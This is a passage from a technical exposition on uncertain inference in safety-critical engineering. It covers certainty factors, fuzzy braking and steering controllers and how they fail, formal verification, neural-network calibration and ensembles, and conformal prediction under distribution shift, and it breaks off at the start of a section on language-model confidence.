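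MYCIN and PROSPECTOR did badly when two pieces of evidence together meant much more, or much less, than the sum of their separate effects. The boiler room is an extreme example. The probability of a leak is 0.019 when one sensor sounds an alarm and the other is silent, but 0.766 when both sound.

Average error is also a poor measure for safety. In the boiler room, the mistake about the sampling line lowers a probability from 0.00106 to 0.00011. An error of less than 0.001 would barely change any of these averages, but here it understates the risk by a factor of more than nine.

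A different defence of certainty factors was that people find them natural to use. Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems*, recruited 60 volunteers at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas. The volunteers learned to diagnose an imaginary machine from its temperature and pressure until they were right about 85 percent of the time. Ten people then used each of six methods to build a system that captured what they had learned. A fault was likely (0.9) only when both readings were high. The researchers ran 30 test cases through each finished system and recorded the share of correct diagnoses:

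| Method | Readings agree | Readings conflict |
|---|---|---|
| EMYCIN | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| PROSPECTOR | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Probability with independence | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Weighted sum | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Fuzzy sets | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Belief functions | 0.93 | 0.60 |

When the readings conflicted, the machine was faulty only 20 percent of the time, so a system that always answered "working" would have been right in about 80 percent of those cases. The volunteers knew this well enough during training, but with EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR they set the strengths of their rules too high and could not tune them for both agreeing and conflicting readings. Vaughan and colleagues caution that the task was very simple and at least one volunteer built an accurate system with each method. Still, a safety engineer could easily miss the problem, because all six methods do well on the ordinary cases that make up most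 of a test set.

Heckerman measured how much a poor method might harm a patient, using Pathfinder, an expert system that diagnoses lymph node diseases. He fed the same expert's probabilities into three methods: Bayes' rule with conditional independence, an odds-based method close to certainty factors, and a simple method inspired by belief functions. A pathologist rated the output for 24 cases on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 8.5 for Bayes' rule, 7.3 for the odds-based method and 0.03 for the belief-function method. The pathologist also estimated how bad each possible misdiagnosis would be. On that measure, using the belief-function method instead of Bayes' rule was equivalent to accepting an extra 1 in 100 risk of death. The odds-based method did no worse than Bayes' rule, because its less accurate numbers led to diagnoses that were just as good.

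The result is stronger evidence against that program than against belief functions in general. Heckerman, who helped write the program, described its developers as novices at the time. Among other faults, the program ignored evidence that ruled out a disease.

Bayes' rule also had weaknesses in Pathfinder. In 5 of the 24 cases the pathologist preferred the odds-based output, apparently because Bayes' rule had treated related microscopic features as separate evidence and so became overconfident. Heckerman had left out two further cases, in which the pathologist found the list of observations confusing and both Bayes' rule and the odds-based method gave every disease in the system a belief of zero. A researcher can set such cases aside, but a controller in a working plant needs a defined response for when the evidence rules out every explanation in its model.

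## Fuzzy control: how it works and where it becomes unsafe

Probabilities, certainty factors and belief functions usually concern statements that are either true or false, such as whether a boiler room has a leak. Fuzzy control starts from vague instructions, such as an operator's rule "if the obstacle is near and you are going fast, brake hard", and turns them into a formula that gives one exact command for each set of measurements. Zadeh published the underlying set theory in 1965. He told Woehr (1994), in *Lotfi Visions Part 2*, that the first successful application was in cement kilns, in 1980. Engineers have since used fuzzy controllers in cranes, lifts, car transmissions and reactors, according to Piegat (2006), in *What Is Not Clear in Fuzzy Control Systems?*

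### From two measurements to one command

A braking controller with four rules is enough to show the method. It measures the distance to an obstacle and the car's speed, and converts them into degrees of membership:

- "near" is 1 up to 20 m and falls in a straight line to 0 at 60 m
- "far" is 1 minus "near"
- "fast" is 0 up to 5 m/s and rises in a straight line to 1 at 15 m/s
- "slow" is 1 minus "fast"

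Each rule recommends a deceleration, in m/s²:

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 8 | 3 |
| Far | 3 | 0 |

Suppose the car is 30 m from the obstacle and travelling at 12 m/s. The distance is 0.75 near and 0.25 far, and the speed is 0.7 fast and 0.3 slow. The controller computes "and" as the smaller of the two memberships, which gives each rule a firing strength. "Near and fast" fires at 0.7, "far and fast" at 0.25, "near and slow" at 0.3 and "far and slow" at 0.25.

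The last step, defuzzification, turns these strengths into a single command. Here it is an average of the four recommendations, weighted by firing strength:

(0.7 × 8 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.25 × 0) ÷ (0.7 + 0.25 + 0.3 + 0.25) = 7.25 ÷ 1.5 = 4.8 m/s².

A steady 2.4 m/s² would stop the car in 30 m, so this command is comfortably safe.

The braking controller averages all four rules. Many controllers first aggregate rules that have the same conclusion, keeping only the highest strength. Two of the braking rules recommend 3 m/s², with strengths of 0.25 and 0.3, so aggregation would keep only the 0.3 and raise the command to 5.2 m/s². In the fullest version of fuzzy control, the conclusions are also fuzzy sets, such as "brake gently". The controller cuts each set off at its rule's strength, takes the maximum where the cut shapes overlap, and uses the centre of gravity of the resulting shape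 as its command.

The controller repeats this calculation many times a second, so it can correct a rough command almost at once. Abramovitch (1994), in *Some Crisp Thoughts on Fuzzy Logic*, thought this explained many of the method's successes, and complained that papers on fuzzy control never gave their sampling rates. Abramovitch also rejected the claim that fuzzy control needs no model of the machine, arguing that the rules contain one because the people who wrote them knew how the machine behaves. On this account, fuzzy logic translates an existing method of controlling the machine into a program, along with any faults in that method.

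### Why the car hits the obstacle

At 40 m, "near" and "far" are both 0.5. At 15 m/s the car is fully fast, so the two "slow" rules do not fire and the command is (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3) ÷ 1 = 5.5 m/s². That is about twice the 2.8 m/s² needed to stop within 40 m, and the car stops with about 13 m to spare.

At 25 m/s and the same distance the command is still 5.5, because "fast" reached its ceiling of 1 at 15 m/s and cannot go higher. But stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. The car now needs 25² ÷ (2 × 40) = 7.8 m/s². Full braking at 8 m/s² would stop it in 39.1 m, just short of the obstacle. The controller does this instead:

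| Distance left (m) | Speed (m/s) | Near | Fast | Braking ordered (m/s²) | Braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25.0 | 0.50 | 1 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| 30 | 22.4 | 0.75 | 1 | 6.8 | 8.4 |
| 20 | 18.8 | 1 | 1 | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| 11.9 | 15.0 | 1 | 1 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 11.3 | 1 | 0.63 | 6.2 | 12.8 |
| 0 | 8.5 | 1 | 0.35 | 4.8 | – |

The car hits the obstacle at about 8.5 m/s, or 31 km/h. It brakes less hard over the last 12 m because the controller starts to classify its speed as "slow". Frequent correction does not help, because the deceleration needed to stop in time passes the 8 m/s² limit after only 3.3 m, 0.13 seconds after the controller first reacts. After that, no command can prevent the collision.

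Road tests might easily miss this, because the same controller stops the car from 25 m/s with about 20 cm to spare if the sensors detect the obstacle at 60 m instead of 40 m. Nothing has broken when the car crashes, so the failure is systematic, and every car with these rules shares it.

### Tuning by trial

A designer who sees the crash will probably adjust the numbers. If "fast" keeps rising to 25 m/s, which is the obvious change, the command at 25 m/s and 40 m stays at 5.5 because "fast" is still 1 there, and the controller eases off sooner as the car slows. Extending "near" so that it equals 1 up to 40 m works better. The controller then brakes at 8 m/s² from the start, but it still eases off below 15 m/s and hits the obstacle at 6.8 m/s.

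Raising the "near and slow" rule from 3 to 8 as well finally stops the car in time. But it also makes a car crawling through traffic at 3 m/s brake as hard as it can when the next car is 40 m ahead, which the driver behind may not be ready for. Each change fixes the case the designer was looking at but also changes how the car brakes in other cases.

Piegat notes that the experts who supply the rules can usually state the boundaries of their terms only roughly, and that two experts on the same plant may give different rules. Many designers therefore use a genetic algorithm to set the numbers. The algorithm breeds variants and selects among them according to a score.

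Automatic tuning can make the labels in a fuzzy system misleading. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (Henry, Dogga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of 411 fuzzy rules that estimates how many more flights a jet engine can make. Its lower levels estimate the health of parts such as the compressor, and its upper levels turn those estimates into remaining life. If a search tuned every level to improve the final estimate, the number labelled "compressor health" could stop measuring the compressor's health. To prevent this, the researchers fitted the health estimates to simulated component data, froze them and fixed the rules that convert health into damage, so that only the upper levels were tuned for remaining life. This reduced accuracy somewhat, as letting the search tune the damage rules too would have cut the typical error from 8.07 to 6.78 flights.

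### Which "and"?

The minimum is only one way to calculate "and". Piegat lists six, and points out that nobody knows which, if any, matches the "and" in an expert's head. His example is a temperature of 38.5 °C, which is 0.5 a medium fever and 0.5 a high one. The right-hand column applies the same operators to the braking controller at 30 m and 12 m/s:

| Operator for "A and B" | "Medium and high" fever | Braking (m/s²) |
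|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| Hamacher product | 0.33 | 4.9 |
| Product, A × B | 0.25 | 5.4 |
| Einstein product | 0.2 | 5.6 |
| Bounded difference, A + B − 1 or 0 if that is negative | 0 | 7.5 |

An expert who approved the four rules has not approved any of these numbers in particular. The bounded difference can also leave the controller with no output. At 40 m and 10 m/s, all four memberships are 0.5, so every rule fires at 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, and the weighted average becomes zero divided by zero.

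The crash from 25 m/s is the same under all these operators, because they all return B when A is 1, and at every point in the car's approach either "fast" or "near" is 1. Reviewers who concentrated on choosing the right operator would have missed the fault.

### Gaps in the rules

Deleting the rule "far and slow, brake at 0" can make the controller brake much harder, though the rule seems to do nothing and a programmer might remove it to save memory. At 56 m and 4 m/s, the original controller commands gentle braking of 0.3 m/s². Without the rule, only "near and slow" fires, with a strength of 0.1, and the average is (0.1 × 3) ÷ 0.1 = 3 m/s². The command is ten times stronger because dividing by the total strength hides how little evidence there was, much as the division in Dempster's rule hides conflict. Beyond 60 m, no rule fires.

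Schildt and Kahn's *Safety Relevant Design of a Fuzzy Controller* describes a temperature and steam-pressure controller with a defence against this last case. A simple, separate hardware watchdog monitors the rules, and if none fires within a set time, it blocks the commands and the plant shuts down. This suits a boiler, which is safe when it is off, but a car in the middle of a bend has no equivalent safe state. The watchdog also can't detect the tenfold error at 56 m, because one rule is still firing.

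Gaps in the rules become more likely as the number of inputs grows. Schildt and Kahn's controller has three inputs described by seven, seven and three terms, which makes 147 combinations for each of its two outputs. They found 86 rules sufficient. Overlapping terms can cover many of the missing combinations, but someone has to check that they do.

### Averaging left and right

Averaging works for braking because a deceleration halfway between 3 and 8 m/s² is a reasonable compromise, but it can fail for steering. If a tree stands in the road, one rule may recommend steering 20 degrees to the left and another 20 degrees to the right. When both rules fire at 0.8, the weighted average is zero and the car drives into the tree. The same fault occurs wherever two actions are safe but the actions between them are not.

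William Kahan, a mathematician known for his work on computer arithmetic, made this complaint more generally when he joined Zadeh's interview with Woehr. He said it was a serious failing that fuzzy systems average contradictory information, because this leaves designers with "no incentive to resolve contradictions". He also thought fuzzy systems were hard to test. Engineers divide a conventional control system into modules and check each against its specification, but Kahan said they could do little with a fuzzy system except try every input and see whether the outputs were satisfactory.

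Zadeh replied that any system of rules can contain contradictions, but that they do less damage in a fuzzy one. He argued that all the rules fire together and the controller combines their weighted outputs, so one wrong rule does not decide the outcome. He cited a demonstration in which a controller with seven rules kept balancing a pendulum after its designer, Takeshi Yamakawa, disabled two of them. Kahan called this "wishful thinking" and suspected that the controller had more rules than it needed.

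The braking controller supports Kahan's argument. If someone mistypes the "near and fast" rule as 3 m/s² instead of 8, the car brakes at 3 m/s² all the way from 40 m and hits the obstacle at 19.6 m/s instead of 8.5. Within 20 m at high speed, only that rule fires, so no other rule can offset the error. Zadeh's graceful degradation depends on several rules covering the same situation, and such overlap is least likely in rare emergencies that few experts have thought to describe.

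Designers can avoid the steering fault by choosing one option before any averaging. Cook, Arnett and Cohen (2017), in *A Fuzzy Logic Approach for Separation Assurance and Collision Avoidance*, did so for small drones. Ordinary logic first decides which way a drone should turn, and a fuzzy controller then sets only how sharply. The choice needs a firm tie-break, or noise in the sensor readings could keep switching the drone between left and right. Kahan made the related point to Woehr that any system that must choose between two options has some small chance of getting stuck between them.

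### Elkan's theorem

In 1993 the computer scientist Charles Elkan questioned the logic itself in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*. Write t(A) for the degree to which A is true. Elkan made four assumptions, each of which sounds reasonable:

- t(A and B) is the smaller of t(A) and t(B)
- t(A or B) is the larger of t(A) and t(B)
- t(not A) is 1 − t(A)
- two statements that are equivalent in ordinary true-or-false logic have the same degree of truth

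It follows that for any statements A and B, t(B) equals either t(A) or 1 − t(A), so the system has at most two truth values. If any statement is completely true, those values are 1 and 0, and fuzzy logic reduces to ordinary two-valued logic.

The proof needs only the equivalence of "not (A and not B)" and "B, or (not A and not B)". Let A be "the obstacle is near" and B "the car is fast". At 52 m and 9 m/s, their degrees are 0.2 and 0.4. The first formula gives 1 − min(0.2, 0.6) = 0.8, while the second gives max(0.4, min(0.8, 0.6)) = 0.6. The results differ whenever t(B) is greater than t(A) and less than 1 − t(A). If two statements had degrees that were not equal and did not sum to 1, one would be further from 0.5 than the other. Taking that statement or its negation as A would put t(B) in this range, so no such pair can exist if equivalent formulas must have equal degrees.

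The usual reply, which is sound, is to reject Elkan's fourth condition. The second formula reduces to the first only if "the car is fast or it is not fast" is completely true. For a vague word it need not be, and at 9 m/s fuzzy logic gives it 0.6. People adopt fuzzy logic partly because they doubt this law for words like "fast", so the condition assumes what they deny. Logicians have also worked out several consistent fuzzy logics, each of which keeps only some classical laws. *Solving Fuzzy Satisfiability via Mixed-Integer Non-Linear Programming* (2026) presents an algorithm for three of them, the Łukasiewicz, Gödel and product logics, and proves it correct. Given formulas with limits on their degrees of truth, which can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, the algorithm determines whether all the limits can hold together.

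A more practical reply is that fuzzy controllers barely use the logic. The braking controller evaluates four short rules once and averages the results, so there is no long chain of deductions in which the inconsistency could build up. Elkan gave much the same explanation for why fuzzy controllers worked.

Even so, the theorem is a reason for caution when maintaining such systems. A programmer may shorten a rule for "near and fast, or near and slow" to "near", which is correct in ordinary logic. But at 15 m and 10 m/s, the longer rule fires at 0.5 and the shorter one at 1. Simplifying a rule this way can change how hard a car brakes, so the change needs a new safety check.

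### The difficulty of proving stability

A controller is stable if it brings the machine back towards its target after a disturbance. Engineers have standard ways to prove stability for linear controllers, whose output is a sum of fixed multiples of its measurements. But a fuzzy controller uses a different formula in each region of its inputs, and usually multiplies the inputs together.

In *Fuzzy Logic Controller Stability Analysis Using a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Approach*, Arnett, Cook and colleagues tried to prove directly that a controller for keeping a pendulum upright meets its requirements. The controller had seven terms for the angle and seven for its rate of change, giving 49 rules. The researchers restricted it to triangular membership functions, multiplication for "and", and a weighted average for the output. This let them rewrite it exactly as 36 formulas, one for each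 region of the input space, and pass these to Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying logical and arithmetical conditions. If Z3 shows that no values break a requirement, the requirement holds for every input, not only those tested.

The Z3 solver proved that the controller pushes in the correcting direction when the angle error and its rate of change have the same sign. The proof places no limit on the push when the pendulum is leaning one way and already swinging back.

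Stability was harder to prove. The usual proof needs a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If it never increases, the pendulum cannot wander off. There is no general method for finding such a function. Arnett and colleagues chose theirs by intuition and a few simulations, and it gave an inconclusive result. This was almost bound to happen, because when the pendulum is momentarily still, their function requires a torque exactly proportional to the sine of the angle, whereas a controller made from triangles produces straight-line segments. The failure therefore reflects the choice of function and leaves open whether the controller is stable. In simulation, the fuzzy controller reached its target and settled faster than the linear one.

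Some classes of fuzzy controller can be proved stable. Tomescu gives conditions that guarantee stability for certain Takagi–Sugeno controllers, in which each rule's conclusion is a number or a formula, as in the braking controller. A controller that fails these conditions may still be stable. Any such proof also relies on a model of the machine, which removes one of the attractions of fuzzy control, that an operator's rules could replace the model.

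Stability would not have prevented the collision in any case. The braking controller never accelerates the car and, left alone, always brings it to rest or very nearly so, but beyond the obstacle.

### What a small rule base allows people to check

The best argument for fuzzy control in safety work is that people with no training in computing can read the rules. Schildt and Kahn argue that this allows an expert on the plant to validate them. The general software that evaluates the rules needs validating only once, and each new application then needs only a review of its own rules. The controller also performs the same operations in every cycle, so its timing is easy to predict. One rule in Schildt and Kahn's printed listing sets the heater to "H_Medium", a term missing from the definitions a page earlier. This is probably a misprint, and a reader can spot it, whereas nobody could spot a wrong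 weight in a neural network by reading the weights.

Readable rules can still be hard to judge. Under one rule in Henry and colleagues' engine system, if one temperature is high, one pressure low and another pressure medium, the compressor's efficiency has changed by −0.00186. An engineer can read that rule but can't tell from reading it whether the number should be −0.002. The braking rules are easier to judge, and most drivers would approve all four, but the danger comes from how the rules combine at a speed nobody considered.

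Testing can check a small controller much more thoroughly than reading can. The braking controller is safe if it always orders a deceleration of at least v² ÷ 2d, where v is the speed and d the distance left, whenever that amount is within the 8 m/s² limit. Testing every whole-number speed up to 40 m/s against every whole-number distance up to 100 m takes 4,000 calculations, which a laptop finishes at once. The failures include 25 m/s at 40 m. Kahan thought a fuzzy system could be checked only by exhaustive testing like this. It is practical with two inputs, but thirteen inputs with ten values each would take ten trillion calculations.

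Henry and colleagues' system has thirteen inputs. With three terms per input, a single set of rules covering every combination would contain 1,594,323 rules. They reduced this to 411 by arranging small groups of rules in a tree, and they chose a form for the system that a solver could handle. They list properties that a solver might prove: outputs stay within their limits, more damage never lengthens the predicted life, every combination of inputs has a rule, and a component estimated as fully failed always gives a remaining life of zero. They have not run a solver and do not claim that the system is certified.

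The braking controller would pass all the equivalent tests that apply to it. Its output stays between 0 and 8 m/s², it never brakes less when the obstacle is nearer or the car is faster, and its rules have no gaps. The car still crashes, because none of the tests checks stopping distance. Henry and colleagues see a similar limit in their own system. Its guarantee about failed components applies to estimated damage, and the sensors give little sign of a damaged fan. On engines where only the fan was failing, the typical error was 19.6 flights, compared with 10 to 13 for most other faults, and the system tended to overestimate how long the engines would last.

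Cook and colleagues' drone controllers show the same difference between proving a property and preventing an accident. A solver proved that the avoidance logic always chose the correct action and that the fuzzy controllers always turned the drone in the right direction. In simulations of mixed traffic, the avoidance system alone was 99.98 percent effective at preventing collisions. It reached 100 percent only when a second system kept the drones further apart. Drones closing at top speed had about two seconds to react, so a correct turn could still come too late. Cook and colleagues also assumed perfect knowledge of every drone's position, although they allowed for error by counting any approach within 60 m horizontally and 50 feet vertically as a collision.

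Formulas become harder for solvers to check as they grow. *ReLIC* (2021) describes a fuzzy model with four inputs that switches between 54 formulas, each multiplying up to four inputs together. The standard solvers, including Z3, never finished checking whether the output always stayed between −1 and 1. Another algebraic method, quantifier elimination, proved one of the two required properties and found an exact set of inputs that violated the other. Arnett later applied formal safety requirements to a drone that learned to fly within a fixed corridor. The drone relied on five distance sensors, according to the science publisher Research Outreach, so it also had few inputs.

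### Fuzzy rules inside neural networks

Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, used the readability of fuzzy rules to make neural networks easier to certify. A neural network learns from examples and stores the result as numerical weights, which mean little to a reviewer. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, Kurd and Kelly observed that no analytical method existed for certifying these networks, so safety-critical systems normally used them only to give advice.

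Kurd and Kelly (2007), in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, took an existing design for a network whose parts correspond to fuzzy rules and added constraints derived from a hazard analysis. Engineers first identify how the output could cause harm, for instance by jumping suddenly, and then limit what each rule may do. The network can keep learning in service, but only within those limits, so the safety argument can rest on them and engineers do not have to predict what the network will learn. Kurd and Kelly (2005), in *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, tried the network on a simulated jet engine, where it could adapt as the engine wore.

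This is a stronger safeguard than readable rules, because the limits hold even if a learned rule is wrong. But somebody must choose the limits in advance, and a limit that suits normal flight may be wrong in an emergency. *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*, a later paper by Kurd, Kelly and colleagues, gives an example. In normal flight the controller keeps the engine 6.6 percent away from surge, a violent disturbance of the airflow that can destroy the engine. A pilot who needs maximum thrust to avoid a collision might be better off with a margin of 1 percent, but a controller held to the normal limit would not allow it. Kurd and colleagues proposed letting the system reassess its limits in flight, which makes the limits depend on uncertain inference about the state of the engine. They also conceded that for controllers with many inputs,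 safety engineers could not practically work out such limits by hand.

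## Confidence estimates from trained models

The braking controller took the distance to the obstacle as given. In a real car, a neural network would probably have to find the obstacle in a camera image, and it would attach a confidence score to the label it chose. Suppose the network has three labels, "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "vehicle", and gives a shape on the road a score of 0.84 for "pedestrian". The way the network computes this score doesn't guarantee that the shape has an 84 percent chance of being a pedestrian, although that is the natural way to read it and is sometimes about right.

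### Where the score comes from

The network first computes a raw score for each label, which can be any number. A formula called softmax then raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the total, so that the outputs are positive and add up to 1. Raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 become 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. If the network doubled all its raw scores, the outputs would be 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002. It would still choose the same label for every image, so it would make the same mistakes, but with higher confidence.

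Training tends to push the scores up. The usual procedure penalises the network by the negative logarithm of its output for the correct label, which is 0.17 for an output of 0.844 and 0.02 for 0.980. Once the network labels nearly all its training images correctly, training can reduce the penalty further by inflating the raw scores, even if the network gets no better at telling pedestrians from cyclists. The network makes more mistakes on new images than on training images, and the inflated scores do not reflect that.

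The three outputs also have to add up to 1 whatever is in front of the camera. If a horse walks into the road, the network might give "cyclist" a score of 0.9 because a horse looks even less like a pedestrian or a vehicle. A fourth label, "something else", helps only if the training images for that label included something similar to a horse.

### Calibration error

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80 percent of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. An engineer sorts test images into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups. Here is an invented test of 100 images:

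| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 60 | 0.96 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 25 | 0.80 | 18 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Below 0.7 | 15 | 0.60 | 9 | 0.60 | 0 |

The calibration error is 0.60 × 0.11 + 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.086.

Temperature scaling, a common repair, divides all the raw scores by a single number. The engineer chooses this number using held-out images, so that confidence matches accuracy more closely. For example, dividing the doubled raw scores by 2 turns a confidence of 0.980 back into 0.844. The network still chooses the same labels, so the repair does not correct any mistakes.

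A low calibration error is not enough for safety. The network was right on 78 of the 100 images. If it gave every answer a confidence of 0.78, its calibration error would be zero, but nobody could use the score to tell a reliable answer from a doubtful one.

The average can also hide a group of images on which the network is dangerously overconfident. Suppose that 45 of the 60 most confident answers were for daytime images, with 43 right, and 15 were for night images, with 8 right. A confidence of 0.96 is then accurate by day, but at night the network is right only about half the time. Lowering the confidence of all 60 answers to 0.85 would close the gap in the table, but the scores would be too low by day and still far too high at night. Fifteen images are also too few to measure accuracy at night well, since 8 right out of 15 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 27 to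 79 percent.

### Ensembles and Bayesian approximations

An ensemble is a group of networks, often about five, that engineers train on the same data from different random starting points. The car's software averages their outputs and records how much they differ. If all five networks give one image a "pedestrian" score of 0.5, and give another image scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.02, the average is 0.5 both times. The matching scores indicate that the first image is ambiguous, perhaps because it is blurred. Most of the scores for the second image are confident but contradictory, which suggests that the training data did not determine how to label such an image.

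Entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, can be used to distinguish the two cases. An even split between "pedestrian" and "not a pedestrian" has an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. The averaged output has an entropy of 1 bit for both images, while the networks' individual entropies average 1 bit for the first image and 0.37 for the second. Subtracting that average from the entropy of the averaged output gives 0 for the first image and 0.63 for the second. This difference is the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from ignorance.

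This estimate does not reflect gaps in the training data that all five networks share. If no training image showed a person in a wheelchair at night, all five may label one as a vehicle with a score of 0.97. Because they learned from the same images, their agreement may add little evidence. Five networks also need about five times as much computing as one, which is a burden in a car that has to react within a fraction of a second.

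A Bayesian neural network extends the idea from five networks to every possible setting of a network's weights. In principle, Bayes' rule gives each setting a probability given the training data, and the output is an average over all the settings, weighted by those probabilities. Nobody can compute this exactly for millions of weights. One approximation finds a single good setting and fits a bell curve around it. Another, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off a random subset of the network's units, runs the image through the rest, and repeats this perhaps 50 times to see how much the output varies.

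Both approximations mostly explore variations on one trained network. They can miss a very different setting of the weights that fits the data equally well, which an ensemble has some chance of finding. The spread can also depend on the designer's choices. Suppose ten units each contribute 0.4 to a raw score of 4. If dropout switches off each unit with probability 0.1 and scales up the others to compensate, the raw score has a standard deviation of 0.42. With probability 0.5, the standard deviation is 1.26, three times as large, although the weights and data are the same. Even an exact Bayesian calculation would assume that the three labels are the only possibilities, so it would assign no probability to a horse.

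### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does not need the score to be a probability. It returns a set of labels and guarantees how often the set will contain the correct one. In the common version, split conformal prediction, an engineer who wants 95 percent coverage (1 − α, with α = 0.05) takes these steps:

1. Set aside n labelled images that played no part in training, say 999.
2. Give each image a strangeness score, such as 1 minus the network's output for the correct label.
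3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the one ranked ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950, so the 950th score becomes the threshold.
4. For a new image, work out the strangeness score of every possible label, and include each label that scores no higher than the threshold.

If the 950th score is 0.90, the set includes every label with an output of at least 0.10. An image with outputs of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 therefore gets the set {pedestrian, cyclist}.

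If the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, the strangeness score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. In 950 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the correct label with a probability of 0.95. This guarantee holds even if the network is overconfident, because the overconfidence also affects the calibration scores that set the threshold.

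A coverage target of 95 percent needs at least 19 calibration images. With only nine, the threshold would be the tenth-ranked score, which does not exist, so the prediction set has to include every label. The true coverage also varies slightly with the calibration set. With 999 images, it lies between roughly 93.5 and 96.5 percent about 19 times in 20.

The more serious limitation is that the 95 percent is an average over all images. Suppose the set contains the correct label for 98 percent of the easiest 90 percent of images but only 68 percent of the hardest 10 percent. Overall coverage is still 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 68 = 95 percent. If the hardest 10 percent are night images, the set leaves out the correct label for almost one in three night images. In 10,000 images there would be 500 such errors, 320 of them among the 1,000 images taken at night.

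An engineer can calibrate on day and night images separately, which gives each group its own guarantee. This works only for groups identified beforehand, and each group needs its own calibration images. Separate guarantees for each label are also possible, but *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) cites earlier work showing that they become harder to achieve as the number of labels grows.

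### When conditions change

The counting argument requires the new image and the calibration images to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Distribution shift breaks this condition. Suppose the engineer calibrated the camera in June, when a tenth of the driving was at night, and by December half the driving is at night. If nothing else changes, coverage falls to 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 68 = 83 percent. The network labels any given image as well as before, but more of the images are hard. Fog or a dirty lens could also lower the 98 and the 68.

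*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) tested both kinds of change on CAMELYON17, a collection of microscope images of lymph nodes from several hospitals. Coverage met its target on test images from the same source as the calibration images, but not on images from a different source. It also missed the target when the researchers resampled the same-source test images to change how common each label was, even though none of those images was of an unfamiliar kind.

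The failure can be much worse than in the December example. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) moved prediction models for chronic kidney disease from the UCI patient records to MIMIC, a hospital database. The models reached only 22 to 25 percent coverage on MIMIC, against a target of 90 percent. In one case coverage fell from 97 to 22 percent.

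This was not visible in the outputs. Two of the models, a logistic regression and a simple Bayesian classifier, returned a single label for 99 to 100 percent of the MIMIC patients, which looks like high confidence. But coverage was about 24 percent, so that label was wrong for roughly three patients in four, a higher error rate than tossing a coin would give.

The study recommends conformal prediction as an alarm, because an operator who sees coverage drop sharply knows at once that the model is outside its valid range. This is useful in a trial, where the researchers already have the diagnoses. In a working clinic, though, nobody can compute coverage until doctors have established which patients have the disease. If doctors rely on the model to choose which patients to test, they may never learn whether the others have it.

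Good results before deployment do not predict which models will stay reliable. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* studied models for tabular data across the disruption caused by COVID-19, again with a 90 percent target. Coverage ranged from 83.6 to 99.9 percent in validation and from 12 to 100 percent on the later test data. Earlier research had found that image classifiers that are more accurate on familiar data tend to be more accurate on unfamiliar data too, but the COVID-19 study found no such relationship for coverage. It proposes instead using the pattern of importance across a model's input features to predict how badly coverage will fail.

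### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair is to collect labelled cases under the new conditions and recalibrate, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* suggests for each new source of images. The guarantee then holds for the new conditions, but somebody has to notice the change first and pay experts to label the cases. The system may keep making decisions in the meantime.

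When only the mix of cases has changed, the engineer can reuse the old calibration images with new weights. In the December example, night driving has gone from a tenth of the total to a half, so each night image would get a weight of 5 and each day image a weight of about 0.56. Reweighting can't correct for fog if none of the calibration images show it.

A third approach uses new images that nobody has labelled. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) let the network label the new images and recalculated the threshold from those labels. The network's preferred label always has the highest output and therefore the lowest strangeness score, so treating it as correct makes the new conditions look easier than they are. To counter this, the researchers mixed in random labels where the network was less certain.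 They also derived a lower limit on coverage, which depends on how well the network did on the original data and how much the new data differ from it. In tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, the method recovered some of the lost coverage, but the sets of labels grew larger. These are standard research images, so a hospital or carmaker would need evidence from its own data.

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts its prediction sets during use, making them larger after a set misses the correct label and slightly smaller after each success. For a 90 percent coverage target, one miss offsets nine successes, so the miss rate settles at about one in ten. In the COVID-19 study, the method restored average coverage even under severe shift, but the sets became much less informative.

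A set that contains every label always contains the correct one, but for the kidney patients that set would be {disease, no disease}, which doesn't help a doctor. The method also needs the correct label soon after each prediction. A forecasting program gets that feedback every day, but a car may never receive the correct label for a shape at the roadside.

### Language models that guess

A language model also produces softmax scores, but for tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The score for an answer therefore depends on its wording. A model asked for the lowest concentration of methane in air that can explode might write "5 percent", "five percent" or "about 5%". These mean nearly the same thing, but the score is split among them. Each wording may therefore score well below 1, even if the model always gives the right figure.

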